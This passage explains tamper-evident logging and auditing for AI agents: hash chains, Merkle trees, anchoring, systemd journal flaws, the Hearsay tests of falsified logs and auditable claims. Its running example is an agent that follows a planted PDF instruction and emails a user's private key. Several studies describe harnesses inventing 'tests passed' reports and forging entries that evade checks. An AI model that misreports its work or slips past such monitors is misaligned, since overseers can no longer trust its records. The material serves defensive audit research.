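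Suppose an attacker takes over the laptop just after the harness has written entry 100. The only key left is $A_{101}$.

- **Entries 1 to 100** are safe from undetected edits. If the attacker changes entry 40 and recomputes the chain, the tags on entries 40 to 100 no longer match, and making new ones would take the erased keys.
- **Entry 100** loses this protection if the attacker arrives before the laptop has erased $A_{100}$.
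- **Entries from 101 on** can contain anything the attacker likes, with valid tags.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from $A_j$, so the attacker can't read the first 100 entries either. That would keep suppliers' bank details private, as long as the laptop has no other copy.

This protection depends on when the attacker gains access to the harness's memory. If the malicious package was already running when the log began, it may have read $A_1$ from that memory, in which case it could rewrite any entry. The scheme is more useful against an agent that starts following planted text halfway through a task and gains access to the harness's memory. The harness must also erase every copy of each old value, because a backup or swap file that contains $A_{40}$ would let the attacker rewrite everything from entry 40 onward.

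### Cutting off the end of a sealed log

Suppose entries 98 to 100 record the theft of the private key. The attacker can't edit them, but he can delete them. The first 97 entries still have valid hashes and tags. He can't write a replacement for entry 98 because $A_{98}$ is gone, so the log ends at entry 97. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect the missing entries at its next contact with the laptop. They also have the laptop end each log with a closing entry, which the attacker couldn't forge at position 98. Ma and Tsudik reply that the trusted machine has no way to determine how many entries there should be, since events don't happen at a fixed rate. A closing entry may also be missing just because the laptop crashed.

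Their answer is a single running tag for the whole log. After entry $j$, with content $x_j$, the laptop computes

$u_j = H(u_{j-1} \parallel \mathrm{HMAC}(A_j, x_j))$

and erases the old running tag, the entry's own HMAC and the key. After entry 100, the attacker finds only $u_{100}$ and $A_{101}$. To pass off the first 97 entries as the whole log he needs $u_{97}$, and he can't compute it from either. He could delete the entire log, but the trusted machine knows that one exists because it received the first key. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) follows the same approach but merges the individual tags with XOR, a simple bit-by-bit operation.

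An attacker can defeat this protection with an old copy of the log. If last night's backup contains the first 97 entries and $u_{97}$, the attacker can restore both, and the shortened log passes verification.

A crash can leave the log and its tag out of step, so a verifier has to allow for accidental mismatches. In a crash attack, the attacker damages the log and then crashes the machine to make the damage look accidental. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019), Blass and Noubir showed that every earlier secure logging system was vulnerable to this. The 2019 paper also proves that if the attacker can watch the log as it grows, a verifier with only a secret key and no further assumptions can't reliably tell the attack from an ordinary crash.

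Ma and Tsudik found another weakness in the way Schneier and Kelsey check a log. Suppose the trusted machine has received entries only up to number 60, and the attacker breaks in after number 100. He alters entry 80, recomputes the plain hashes from there on, and leaves the old tags in place. Then he writes entry 101 with a valid tag under $A_{101}$. Anyone who checks the chain and only the last tag will accept the log, though checking every tag would expose the change. Schneier and Kelsey describe a correct tag on one entry as practically a tag on all the earlier ones, which is true only if the attacker didn't have the key for that tag.

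A verifier needs the first key to check the running tag, but anyone with that key can forge a log. Ma and Tsudik therefore keep two running tags under different keys, one for ordinary verifiers and one that only the trusted machine can check. They also propose a version with signatures that anyone can verify. Their fastest variant took about 5.6 milliseconds per entry on a laptop of the time, and 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries. But *Accountability of Things* (2023) reports that later work found the signature-based scheme insecure because it leaked secrets.

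### What went wrong in systemd's sealed journal

Forward-secure logging is already available on many Linux machines. systemd, the software that starts and manages their services, includes a logging component called journald, which can seal its logs with changing keys. Dörre and Ottenhues (2023), in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, examined the code and found three ways around the seal in version 253:

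- An attacker could change past entries and adjust the file so that the integrity check reported no error, as Debian's *CVE-2023-31439* describes. The cause was a missing check in the code.
- An attacker could cut a sealed log short and resume sealing, again without an error, according to Launchpad's *CVE 2023-31438*.
- An attacker could hide sealed entries from some views of the log, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database.

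The vendor's response is known only second-hand. According to all three records, it reportedly sent "a reply denying that any of the finding was a security vulnerability". That is hard to accept for the first flaw, since the purpose of a seal is to detect changes to past entries. In a later version of their paper, Dörre and Ottenhues say that systemd has merged their patches and that journald's sealing is now based on their scheme. Debian still lists its packages as vulnerable, up to version 262-1. Its record may be out of date, or a fix may be incomplete, so anyone who relies on the seal should test it on their own version.

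### Merkle trees

Checking a forward-secure log is also slow. To verify one entry, the verifier has to derive every key up to it, so the work grows with the log's length, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026). A plain hash chain has a similar drawback, since connecting an early entry to the latest hash requires all the entries in between. This hardly matters for the invoice errand, but it does if the user wants to show the mail company one entry out of a million and keep the rest private.

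A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs. For the errand's four entries, let $l_1$ to $l_4$ be their individual hashes. Then

$p = H(l_1 \parallel l_2), \qquad q = H(l_3 \parallel l_4), \qquad R_4 = H(p \parallel q)$

The last value, $R_4$, is the root, and it serves as the checkpoint for the whole log.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the user sends the mail company that entry, $l_4$ and $p$. The company hashes the entry to get $l_3$, combines it with $l_4$ to get $q$, combines $p$ and $q$, and compares the result with its copy of $R_4$. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below it. Since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

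A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with exactly the entries of a shorter one. Suppose the log grows to six entries. Its new root is

$R_6 = H(R_4 \parallel H(l_5 \parallel l_6))$

Anyone who saved $R_4$ needs only the hash that combines $l_5$ and $l_6$ to compute $R_6$. If the harness had altered entry 3 after $R_4$ was saved, it couldn't supply a hash that combines with $R_4$ to give the new root. Checking logs of other lengths takes a few more hashes, but the number grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

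In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach (2009) with efficient versions of both proofs. Certificate Transparency then used such trees across the internet, in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. However, a tree is no harder to rebuild than a chain. A program that controls the log can alter an entry and compute a new root, so someone else has to hold the old root.

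### Different logs for different people

Suppose a company runs the agent for the user. After the theft, the company shows the user a log in which the agent emailed the private key, and shows its insurer one in which the agent stopped after reading the key. The two logs have the same early entries and then differ. Every hash in both logs is correct, and each log passes every consistency check against the checkpoints its own reader saved.

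This is called a split view, or equivocation. Each reader's log verifies on its own, so the user and the insurer can discover the split only by comparing checkpoints. If both have a root for four entries, the roots will differ. If one has a root for four entries and the other for six, they can ask the company for a consistency proof, which it can't produce.

Publishing every checkpoint in one place that everyone checks makes the comparison much easier. In Agent Flight Recorder, the operator posts them on a public blockchain. If the same account posts two different checkpoints for one batch of events, the earlier one counts, and Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the later one as evidence of misbehavior. Readers still have to learn from the operator, outside the blockchain, which account belongs to the recorder, for example through a signed statement. An operator who gave two customers different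 account details could again show them different checkpoints.

### What two tamper tests detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested both the hash chain alone and what a Merkle tree and published roots add to it, using the same log of 10,000 events. Each figure below is based on ten trials.

| Layers in place | Edit | Deletion | Swap | Split view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log, with or without structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
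| Hash chain added | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle tree for every 100 events added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Roots published on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Merkle layer detected the changes to the final event that the chain had missed, because the recorder fixes a batch's hashes when it closes the batch, and the altered event no longer matched. But the test left the stored tree alone. All the hashes were still on the same machine at that stage, so a real attacker could have changed the event and rebuilt the tree to match. Detection also depended on the log's length. The 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last event was in a closed batch, but a log of 10,050 events would have ended with 50 that no tree covered yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting the removal of events from the end of the log after a break-in requires copies on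 another machine.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a log of people's signed decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. Each entry has an HMAC, computed with a secret key from the entry's sequence number, its content and the previous entry's HMAC. Fernandez made five kinds of change to ten-entry logs, 100 times each, and the verifier detected all 500. In the most elaborate attack, the attacker invented a new HMAC for the first entry and copied it into the second so that the link would match. The verifier rejected the first entry because its HMAC was wrong.

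That result assumes the attacker doesn't have the key. The process that writes the log has to use the key, so an attacker who takes over that process could make a valid HMAC for any entry. The key doesn't change, unlike in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, so stealing it exposes the entire log to tampering. The attacker could then delete or reorder decisions but couldn't invent one, because each carries a person's own signature. None of the five changes removed entries from the end of the log, which would have left the remaining HMACs valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues reached 100% without a secret in the chain, but their method relies on a published root for every batch.

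NovaFabric combines several of these protections. It signs the record of a whole session, gets a trusted timestamp for it, and adds it to a Merkle log. Its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. He warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would reveal. He designed the records so that outsiders could verify them with standard tools, but no independent verifier has tried yet.

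### Time-stamps, public logs and blockchains

Anchoring means placing a checkpoint with a party that the log's writer doesn't control. The harness can send a root to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time, usually in the RFC 3161 format. It can also submit the root to a public Merkle log that someone else runs, or put it in a transaction on a public blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain.

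| | Trusted time-stamp | Public log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to trust | The authority's key and clock | The log's operator, unless readers compare checkpoints | Nobody in particular, but the chain must stay available and its history final |
| Cost | Low | Low | About $0.002 per anchor on a cheap secondary network, or $6.89 on Ethereum itself |
| Who receives information | The authority gets the hash and learns who asked and when | Anyone can see the hash and when it appeared | Anyone can see the hash, the time and the account, permanently |
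| What remains unprotected | Entries since the last time-stamp | Entries since the last root the log accepted | Entries since the last confirmed transaction |

The blockchain prices come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees. They didn't test their system against time-stamps or public logs. They think write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a time-stamp or public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when both sides have agreed on an auditor. They think a blockchain is worth the cost when parties who may end up in a dispute haven't agreed on anybody to trust, so one person sorting invoices would rarely need one.

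In all three cases the anchored value is only a hash, so the invoices stay private. But frequent public anchors can reveal when an agent is working. If the user loses the log, the anchor proves only that a log existed.

An anchor shows that the data existed by a certain time, as Brömme explains. It doesn't show when the event took place or whether the entry is true. It also can't reveal an action the harness never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this for any checkpoint of a party's own entries.

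Anchoring more often costs more. At one event per second, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate these costs for 100,000 events on the cheaper network:

| Events per anchor | Longest unprotected interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

They say the $2.30 setting makes intervals of less than a minute practical, but by their own figures that requires batches of 50 or fewer. The interval is also slightly longer in practice, because the network needs time to confirm each transaction. If the connection fails, the interval keeps growing until the connection returns, and a malicious program could cause the failure. An operator can also delay anchors deliberately, which outsiders will notice only if somebody is watching for the anchors.

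A fixed schedule doesn't suit an agent well, because the agent could read the private key and email it within two seconds, much less time than one batch covers. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that a high-risk robot anchor its log after every privileged action, while a simulator could wait until the end of each mission. On the errand, the harness could record each outgoing email, anchor that record, and send the email only once the anchor is confirmed. With a time-stamping authority, this should delay the email only briefly. If a program later deleted the entry, the log would no longer match the anchor.

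## Whether a verified log is complete and true

Even if the harness anchors every entry in the errand's log immediately, the log may be missing the call that read `id_ed25519` because the harness never wrote an entry for it. The sequence numbers would still be consecutive, since the harness numbers only the entries it writes.

A reader of the log may want to ask three different things:

- **Integrity:** has anyone changed an entry since the harness wrote it?
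- **Completeness:** did the harness record every relevant event?
- **Truth:** was each entry correct when the harness wrote it?

Hash chains, signatures and anchors address a log's integrity, but not its completeness or truth, which are also separate from each other. A log could list every email but give the wrong recipient for one of them, or contain only true entries but omit the email that matters. Truth also depends on what an entry claims. If the model falsely writes that it sent only the September bill, and the harness copies that message word for word, the log accurately records a false statement.

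### A draft standard that claims to account for every action

The Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, or *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), is an Internet-Draft about packaging an agent's log as evidence. It describes a compressed archive that holds a hash-chained log, an optional signature, the signer's public key and a small program to check them. According to the September version, anyone can use the archive to verify that every action in a session is "accounted for and unmodified".

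A hash chain covers only the entries that the harness wrote, so it can't show that every action was logged. The draft's security section says that an agent in control of its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start, and it recommends logging through a separate process, secure hardware or an outside service. Stone's first version, from March, had a shorter warning that an agent could fabricate actions. Both versions list completeness among the things AIVS proves, but there it means only that nobody has inserted or deleted entries in the chain.

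The word "unmodified" is also wrong for the most important parts of an entry. Each hash covers seven fields: the entry's number, the session, the type of action, the tool's name, the cost, the time and the previous hash. It leaves out the tool's inputs, its outputs and any error. In an AIVS entry for the theft, the hash would therefore cover the name `read_file` but not the path. A malicious program could replace `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` with the path of an invoice, and every hash would still match. The signature would also stay valid, because it covers only a hash of the entries' hashes. An anchor would have the same gap.

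Stone left these fields out of the hash on purpose, so that software could shorten outputs and redact secrets without breaking the chain. Salted digests of the fields would allow both and still reveal an edit. The draft says that storing the JavaScript an agent runs gives cryptographic proof of what ran, but the stored code is in one of the unhashed fields.

Whoever sends the archive also supplies the verification program inside it, so a forger could include one that always reports success. The draft also offers a separately distributed verifier, which avoids this problem.

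AIVS is one person's submission and is not an IETF standard. W3C's Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group, which Stone co-chairs, treats it as a starting point for discussion.

### Logs with only one writer

*Hearsay*, a preprint, examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, one of them with a checksum. Claude Code wasn't in the sample because its source isn't public.

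A language model made these judgments and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no such log in any of the 16 frameworks. Human checkers looked only at other properties of the frameworks, and agreed with the model on 26 of 33 judgments. The finding therefore depends on two models' reading of the code. It is still plausible, because most of these logs exist to let a user resume a session.

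The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would stop a harness from falsifying its log. They added a chain to the coding agent aider's own log and altered the program to falsify the log during the run. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence, attributed to the model, saying that it had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This result was inevitable, but it usefully demonstrates that a valid chain does not prove what an agent did.

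A log can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If a reply contains several calls or an unsupported argument, the harness rejects it and prompts the model again, saving neither the reply nor the rejection. When researchers ran the released version with GPT-5.5, 19 of the 28 logs lacked calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

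The gaps in SWE-agent's logs are less serious than they sound, because the refused calls never ran. But a refused call can be the best early sign of trouble. If the model on the invoice errand had asked for `id_ed25519` and an invoice in the same reply, a harness like this would not have recorded the request. Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 had gaps or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

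### How often readers notice a false log

A careful reader might notice that something is wrong with a log even if the hashes match. To test this, *Hearsay* used logs from five harnesses that had each worked on 14 coding tasks. The researchers copied 115 logs and changed one thing in each copy. They removed an item, rewrote one (by turning a failed test into a passed one, for example) or added one that never happened. Three models read the originals and the copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also judged the logs, three to each log, and the majority decided.

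| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

If one log in twenty had been altered, false alarms would mean that only about a third of Claude's warnings were correct, and about a tenth of Gemini's. Less careful forgeries would be easier to catch, because the researchers had repaired these until Claude, given both copies side by side, could do little better than guess which one had been altered.

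Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful logs, so neither model could tell the difference. Claude doubted all 14 logs with the invented sentence about the tests, because they contained no output from any such test. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time.

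The models could still get useful answers from a log. They correctly named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74–91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. Gemini claimed that something other than the agent's own words supported 96% of the passages it quoted, but the figure was 41% under a fixed rule that checked who had written each passage. A user who asks a model to audit the invoice log should therefore be wary when the model says the log supports its conclusions.

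### A second writer outside the harness

Nobody can find a missing entry by studying the log alone if the log reads as orderly without it. An independent account of the same run makes the search much simpler. *Hearsay* calls the component that keeps this account a second writer. It sits at two places the harness can't avoid:

- **Between the harness and the model.** A proxy, which all the model traffic has to pass through, records every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
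- **Between the harness and the operating system.** A monitor records each process that starts, its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure) and each file that changes.

Both write to a ledger that the harness can't alter. The ledger is itself a hash chain, and a public service time-stamps its latest entry. The second writer also copies the harness's log as it grows, so that later edits to that log can be detected.

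After the run, a program compares the ledger with the log in both directions. Anything in the ledger that the log lacks is an omission. Anything in the log that the ledger lacks is an invention or a rewrite, and the search for these is called the reverse check. For the errand, the comparison might look like this:

| Ledger | Harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks to read `scan_022.pdf` | The same request | Match |
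| The model asks to read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Nothing | Omission |
| The model asks to email the stranger | The model asks to email the accountant | Rewrite |
| Nothing | The model says it ignored an instruction in the PDF | Invention |

The program matches text and does not judge plausibility. For each log format, it needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to divide the log into messages, tool arguments and tool outputs. It also needs a list of exemptions, because a harness legitimately writes some text of its own that never goes to the model.

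### Tests of the second writer

The comparison caught all 28 of aider's deliberate falsehoods. The researchers then tried it on logs for which they hadn't written the rules, reading one log at a time as an auditor would:

| Logs | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out logs from DeepSeek's runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with all exemptions |
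| GPT-5.5's runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5's runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row's false-alarm rate of 1 in 115 is too favorable. Most of the 37 flagged logs had the same harmless feature, a final tool output missing from the ledger because the harness never sent it back to the model. The researchers had originally exempted this feature for one format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the logs. With the original list of exemptions, an auditor would have faced a false-alarm rate of 37 in 115.

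The runs with GPT-5.5 are better evidence, because the researchers had committed every rule and exemption before the logs existed. The rules raised no false alarms in 84 clean logs, though the true rate could still be 3 or 4%. They flagged every one of these logs when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different task, so they weren't simply too lax to flag anything. The search for omissions found gaps in 15 of the 84 logs, but these were real gaps in SWE-agent's logging.

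The count of 52 in the last row includes a correction. The scoring script chosen in advance couldn't properly read the exported database for one harness, opencode, and found only 3 of 8 omissions. It found all 8 after the researchers decoded the export.

They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries to the log that would pass the checks. None of its 65 attempts with new text passed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log did, because the reverse check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger at all. After a small repair, a stricter version that lets each ledger entry account for only one log entry stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean logs from cline, another of the harnesses.

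Running the second writer takes few resources. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the log. The test version took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the second writer kept each rewrite. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

### When the harness also deceives the model

A ledger of model traffic records whatever the harness sends the model, even if it is false. *Hearsay* tested this with a harness that changed the output of a failed test to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The log and the model traffic then agreed, but both were false. The operating system's exit code still showed that the test process had failed. Checking the exit code caught all 11 runs in which the harness changed a failure to a pass, and raised no alarms in 14 honest runs.

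In two of the runs, the code was still broken at the end. Claude correctly said so when it had only the log, but when it also had the ledger, which repeated the false result, it said the code was fixed in both. More records don't necessarily help a reader who can't tell which of them are independent.

An exit code also carries very little information. Suppose the harness emails the private key to the stranger, but reports to the model and records in the log that it sent the September bill to the accountant. The mail program would exit successfully whichever email it sent. To detect the false report, the second writer would need the message itself or the mail service's record of it.

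The reverse check skips prompts, because nothing in the setup confirms what a user typed. A harness could therefore invent a user instruction undetected and shift the blame for the email to the user. The check also skips a run's final tool output, for which the ledger has at most an exit code. One of the two alterations it missed in the main GPT-5.5 test changed a failed test to a pass in that output.

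The researchers assumed that the operator, who runs the second writer, is honest. An operator who rewrites the ledger could make it agree with a false log. The model's provider may have its own copies of the model calls. In the main GPT-5.5 test, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger byte for byte. In the later runs with two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The provider's copies don't cover anything that happened on the user's machine.

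These results all come from one operator's tests on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers made most of the alterations themselves. They ran the three consumer products in the sample with every confirmation answered in advance, so nobody has tested the method on a log of real user approvals. The text matching should also work on longer tasks, but the list of exemptions would probably grow with each new harness and each update.

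### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

The idea of checking one party's log against another's is older than AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system for networks of computers that don't trust each other. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and signs its messages. Any other computer can request the log and check it in two ways:

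1. It compares the log with the signed messages that other computers received. A computer that omits a message it sent can't remove the recipient's copy.
2. It replays the log through a trusted copy of the software. If that copy would have sent different messages, the computer has broken the rules.

The replay works only if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models usually aren't run that way. An auditor could instead treat the model's recorded replies as inputs and replay only the harness, but this would require the exact version of the harness and everything it received. The text comparison in *Hearsay* avoids replay, but it can't show whether the harness handled a reply correctly.

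*Hearsay* cites as a forerunner *Accountable Virtual Machines*, a 2010 paper by Haeberlen and others that applies the approach to software inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine records the software's inputs so that an auditor can replay the run.

Haeberlen and colleagues note that such systems detect only faults that affect a message to an honest computer, and can't easily verify reports about the outside world. If a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, its log may be complete and consistent but still wrong. Somebody would need a second station nearby or a satellite image to find the error. Similarly, they could check an agent's record of an email against the mail service, which received the actual message.

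### A second writer on a desktop

In the GPT-5.5 runs, each harness worked in a sandbox that could reach the network only through the proxy. On the errand, the agent works among the user's own programs, and some of its actions happen inside them. If it clicked Send on the mail site, the ledger would show the coordinates of the click but not what the browser sent.

A second writer for a desktop agent would therefore have to record more kinds of events, and most of them contain private information:

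| What to record | What it could reveal on the errand | What else it would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | Requests to read the key and email it | Suppliers' bank details and everything else the agent read |
| File reads as well as changes | The harness opening `id_ed25519` itself, without starting another process | The names of private files, and their contents if the ledger keeps them |
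| Processes and their arguments | The command that ran `sort.py` | Passwords typed into commands |
| Network requests before encryption | The email's real recipient and attachment | Login tokens and other messages |
| Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes | What was under the pointer when the agent clicked | Anything else on the screen, including what the user types |

The second writer would also have to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If both work in the same browser under the same account, a request to the mail service may look the same whoever caused it. A separate account and desktop for the agent, as in Microsoft's preview, would make this easier and keep most of the user's activity out of the ledger.

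If the user runs the second writer, anyone with an administrator's password can put false entries in the ledger, so a company in a dispute with the user has little reason to trust it. If the company runs it, the company receives a detailed account of the user's work. The provider's copies involve a similar choice, because they exist only if the provider stores the user's prompts. *Hearsay* used invented data and public code, so its storage figures don't measure this loss of privacy. They also exclude screenshots.

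The ledger would also attract attackers because, like the harness's transcript, it would contain a copy of the private key if the agent had read that key. The second writer could encrypt its entries with a public key whose private half is on another device, and delete them after a few weeks.

It could also store salted digests instead of the text. A verifier could then confirm that a message in the harness's log matched one in the ledger, as long as the harness hadn't shortened or reformatted it. This would protect the suppliers' bank details, but it would make omissions much harder to investigate. If a digest had no matching entry in the log, the user couldn't tell from it that the missing message was a request for `id_ed25519`.

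## Which claims about an agent a log can settle

A company that runs an agent may assure its customers that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim, however good the company's logs are, because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval, or which records would prove it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Yue Zhao and colleagues, sets out what such a claim needs before anyone checks it against a log, and what kind of log can then confirm or refute it.

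### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable if whoever makes it has specified four things:

1. the policy the agent had to follow, including its version
2. the actions and the period the claim covers
3. the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the rule for reaching a verdict from those records

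The parties have to agree on all four before reaching a verdict. This idea comes from professional assurance, where an auditor confirms that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting a job. "Our agent is safe" fails on all four. For the invoice errand, "the agent kept to its task" could be restated as "between 9:00 and 10:00 on October 5, the agent opened no personal file outside `invoices`, according to the operating system's record of file access".

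If a claim is that every action in its scope met a policy, an auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
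- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor then names the missing record.

Even excellent records can't settle some claims. Whether an agent followed a policy that it "discloses no identifying information" depends on what its messages mean, which can't be determined from a log's fields. A log also can't show that it is tamper-proof, because a successful check shows only that this copy matches its hashes and checkpoints.

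### Why the agent's own log can't show that every action complied

Suppose the claim is that every email the agent sent in March had a valid grant, and the only evidence is a log written by the team that runs the agent. Two different histories could lie behind that log:

- The agent sent emails A and B, both with valid grants. The log lists A and B.
- The agent sent A and B with valid grants and also sent C without one. The harness left C out, so the log lists A and B.

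The claim is true if the agent sent only A and B, and false if it also sent C. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else has to give the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent C and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. The same argument applies to any log that contains no violations, because the harness could have omitted a violation. Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't change this, since they would cover only A and B in either case.

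Refuting the claim takes much less evidence, because it covers every email and a single counterexample makes it false. Suppose the company's mail gateway, a server that all its outgoing mail must pass through, recorded the agent sending C. If a complete log of grants contains none for C, the auditor can refute the claim without checking any other email. For some claims, one record can be enough. If the claim is that the agent opened only invoices, the harness's entry for `id_ed25519` refutes it, provided the entry is genuine.

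Zhao and colleagues prove these results in a model with four main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action that didn't happen.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
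- If an independent record shows an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

The first assumption is generous, since the altered harness in the *Hearsay* experiment invented entries as well as omitting them. Dropping it doesn't make the agent's own log more conclusive, because more histories could then have produced the same entries. It also makes a finding of "contradicted" less reliable, because a false entry could make a compliant agent look guilty. The assumption about approvals is also doubtful on a personal machine, where an agent that controls the screen might click the approval button itself.

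In this model, a claim needs an independent record to be supported, but that record may not be enough. The mail gateway covers only the company's own mail, and an agent with a browser could send the same document from a private webmail account. The gateway's log could therefore help support a claim about email from the company's addresses, but not one about everything that leaves the company.

### One email claim in five states of evidence

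Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which a firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. They made up the records for teaching and didn't run an agent. The firm's policy, P-7, covers emails with attachments to outside addresses. Each must fall within a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the agent sent the email. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of this policy.

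Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, an authorization server (a separate service that issues grants) writes another, and the mail gateway writes the third. The gateway computes the hash of each attachment itself.

This claim is narrower than "a person approves every external email". It doesn't cover emails without attachments, even one with a tax number in its text. It also allows a single approval for several documents going to the same recipient.

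| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable. The settings show what the agent could do, but not what it sent. |
| B | For email `tx-19`, all three logs agree on the recipient and hash. The server recorded the user's approval four seconds before delivery. | This email complied. The claim still depends on the rest of March. |
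| C | Email `tx-23` went to a press address. The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window but no grant. The server's log is complete for the period and has no grant either. | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted. |
| D | For `tx-31`, the agent's log has no grant and no identifier to match it with other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. | Undecidable for this email |
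| E | The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four. The server has no grant for the fourth. | Undecidable for the fourth email, because nothing shows who sent it |

No surviving record contains a grant for `tx-23` or `tx-31`, but the findings differ. The server's log is complete for `tx-23`, so the grant never existed. The firm lost an hour of the log that may have included a grant for `tx-31`. Zhao and colleagues would report that loss as a failure of record-keeping, separate from the verdict on the claim. This is fair to a firm that lost its log by accident, but a firm expecting a bad verdict could gain by losing its log on purpose. A customer may want a contract that makes a missing log a breach in itself.

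Even without `tx-23`, the claim would not have been supported. To support it, the auditor would have had to match every March delivery in the gateway's log with a grant. In state E, the agent's log may also have been rewritten, since nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint.

Zhao and colleagues haven't tested how well auditors do with this method. They suggest planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

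### A confirmation in the chat window compared with a grant

In state C, the agent's log has an entry that the user `alvarez` confirmed the email. This entry can't settle whether the user approved it, because the agent's own interface wrote the entry and the log could look the same if nobody had approved the email. Nothing outside the agent shows which recipient and attachment the user saw, or whether the user saw anything.

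A grant under P-7 provides better evidence because the authorization server records the approval in a log the agent can't edit, and because the grant is bound to one recipient and one attachment hash. If the user approves sending the September bill to the accountant and the agent attaches `id_ed25519` instead, the hash the gateway computes won't match the one in the grant.

Zhao and colleagues quote AIMS, an IETF draft on agents' identities and permissions, which states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft requires a confirmation to be tied to a grant from the authorization server. The firm's own policy requires such a grant for every external email.

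In the errand example, even a well-designed approval prompt produces only a confirmation if the harness displays it and logs the click. To make the approval a grant, the mail service could show the recipient and attachment on the user's phone, record the user's response in its own log, and refuse any message that differs from what the user approved. The service could then block the wrong email as well as provide evidence about it afterward.

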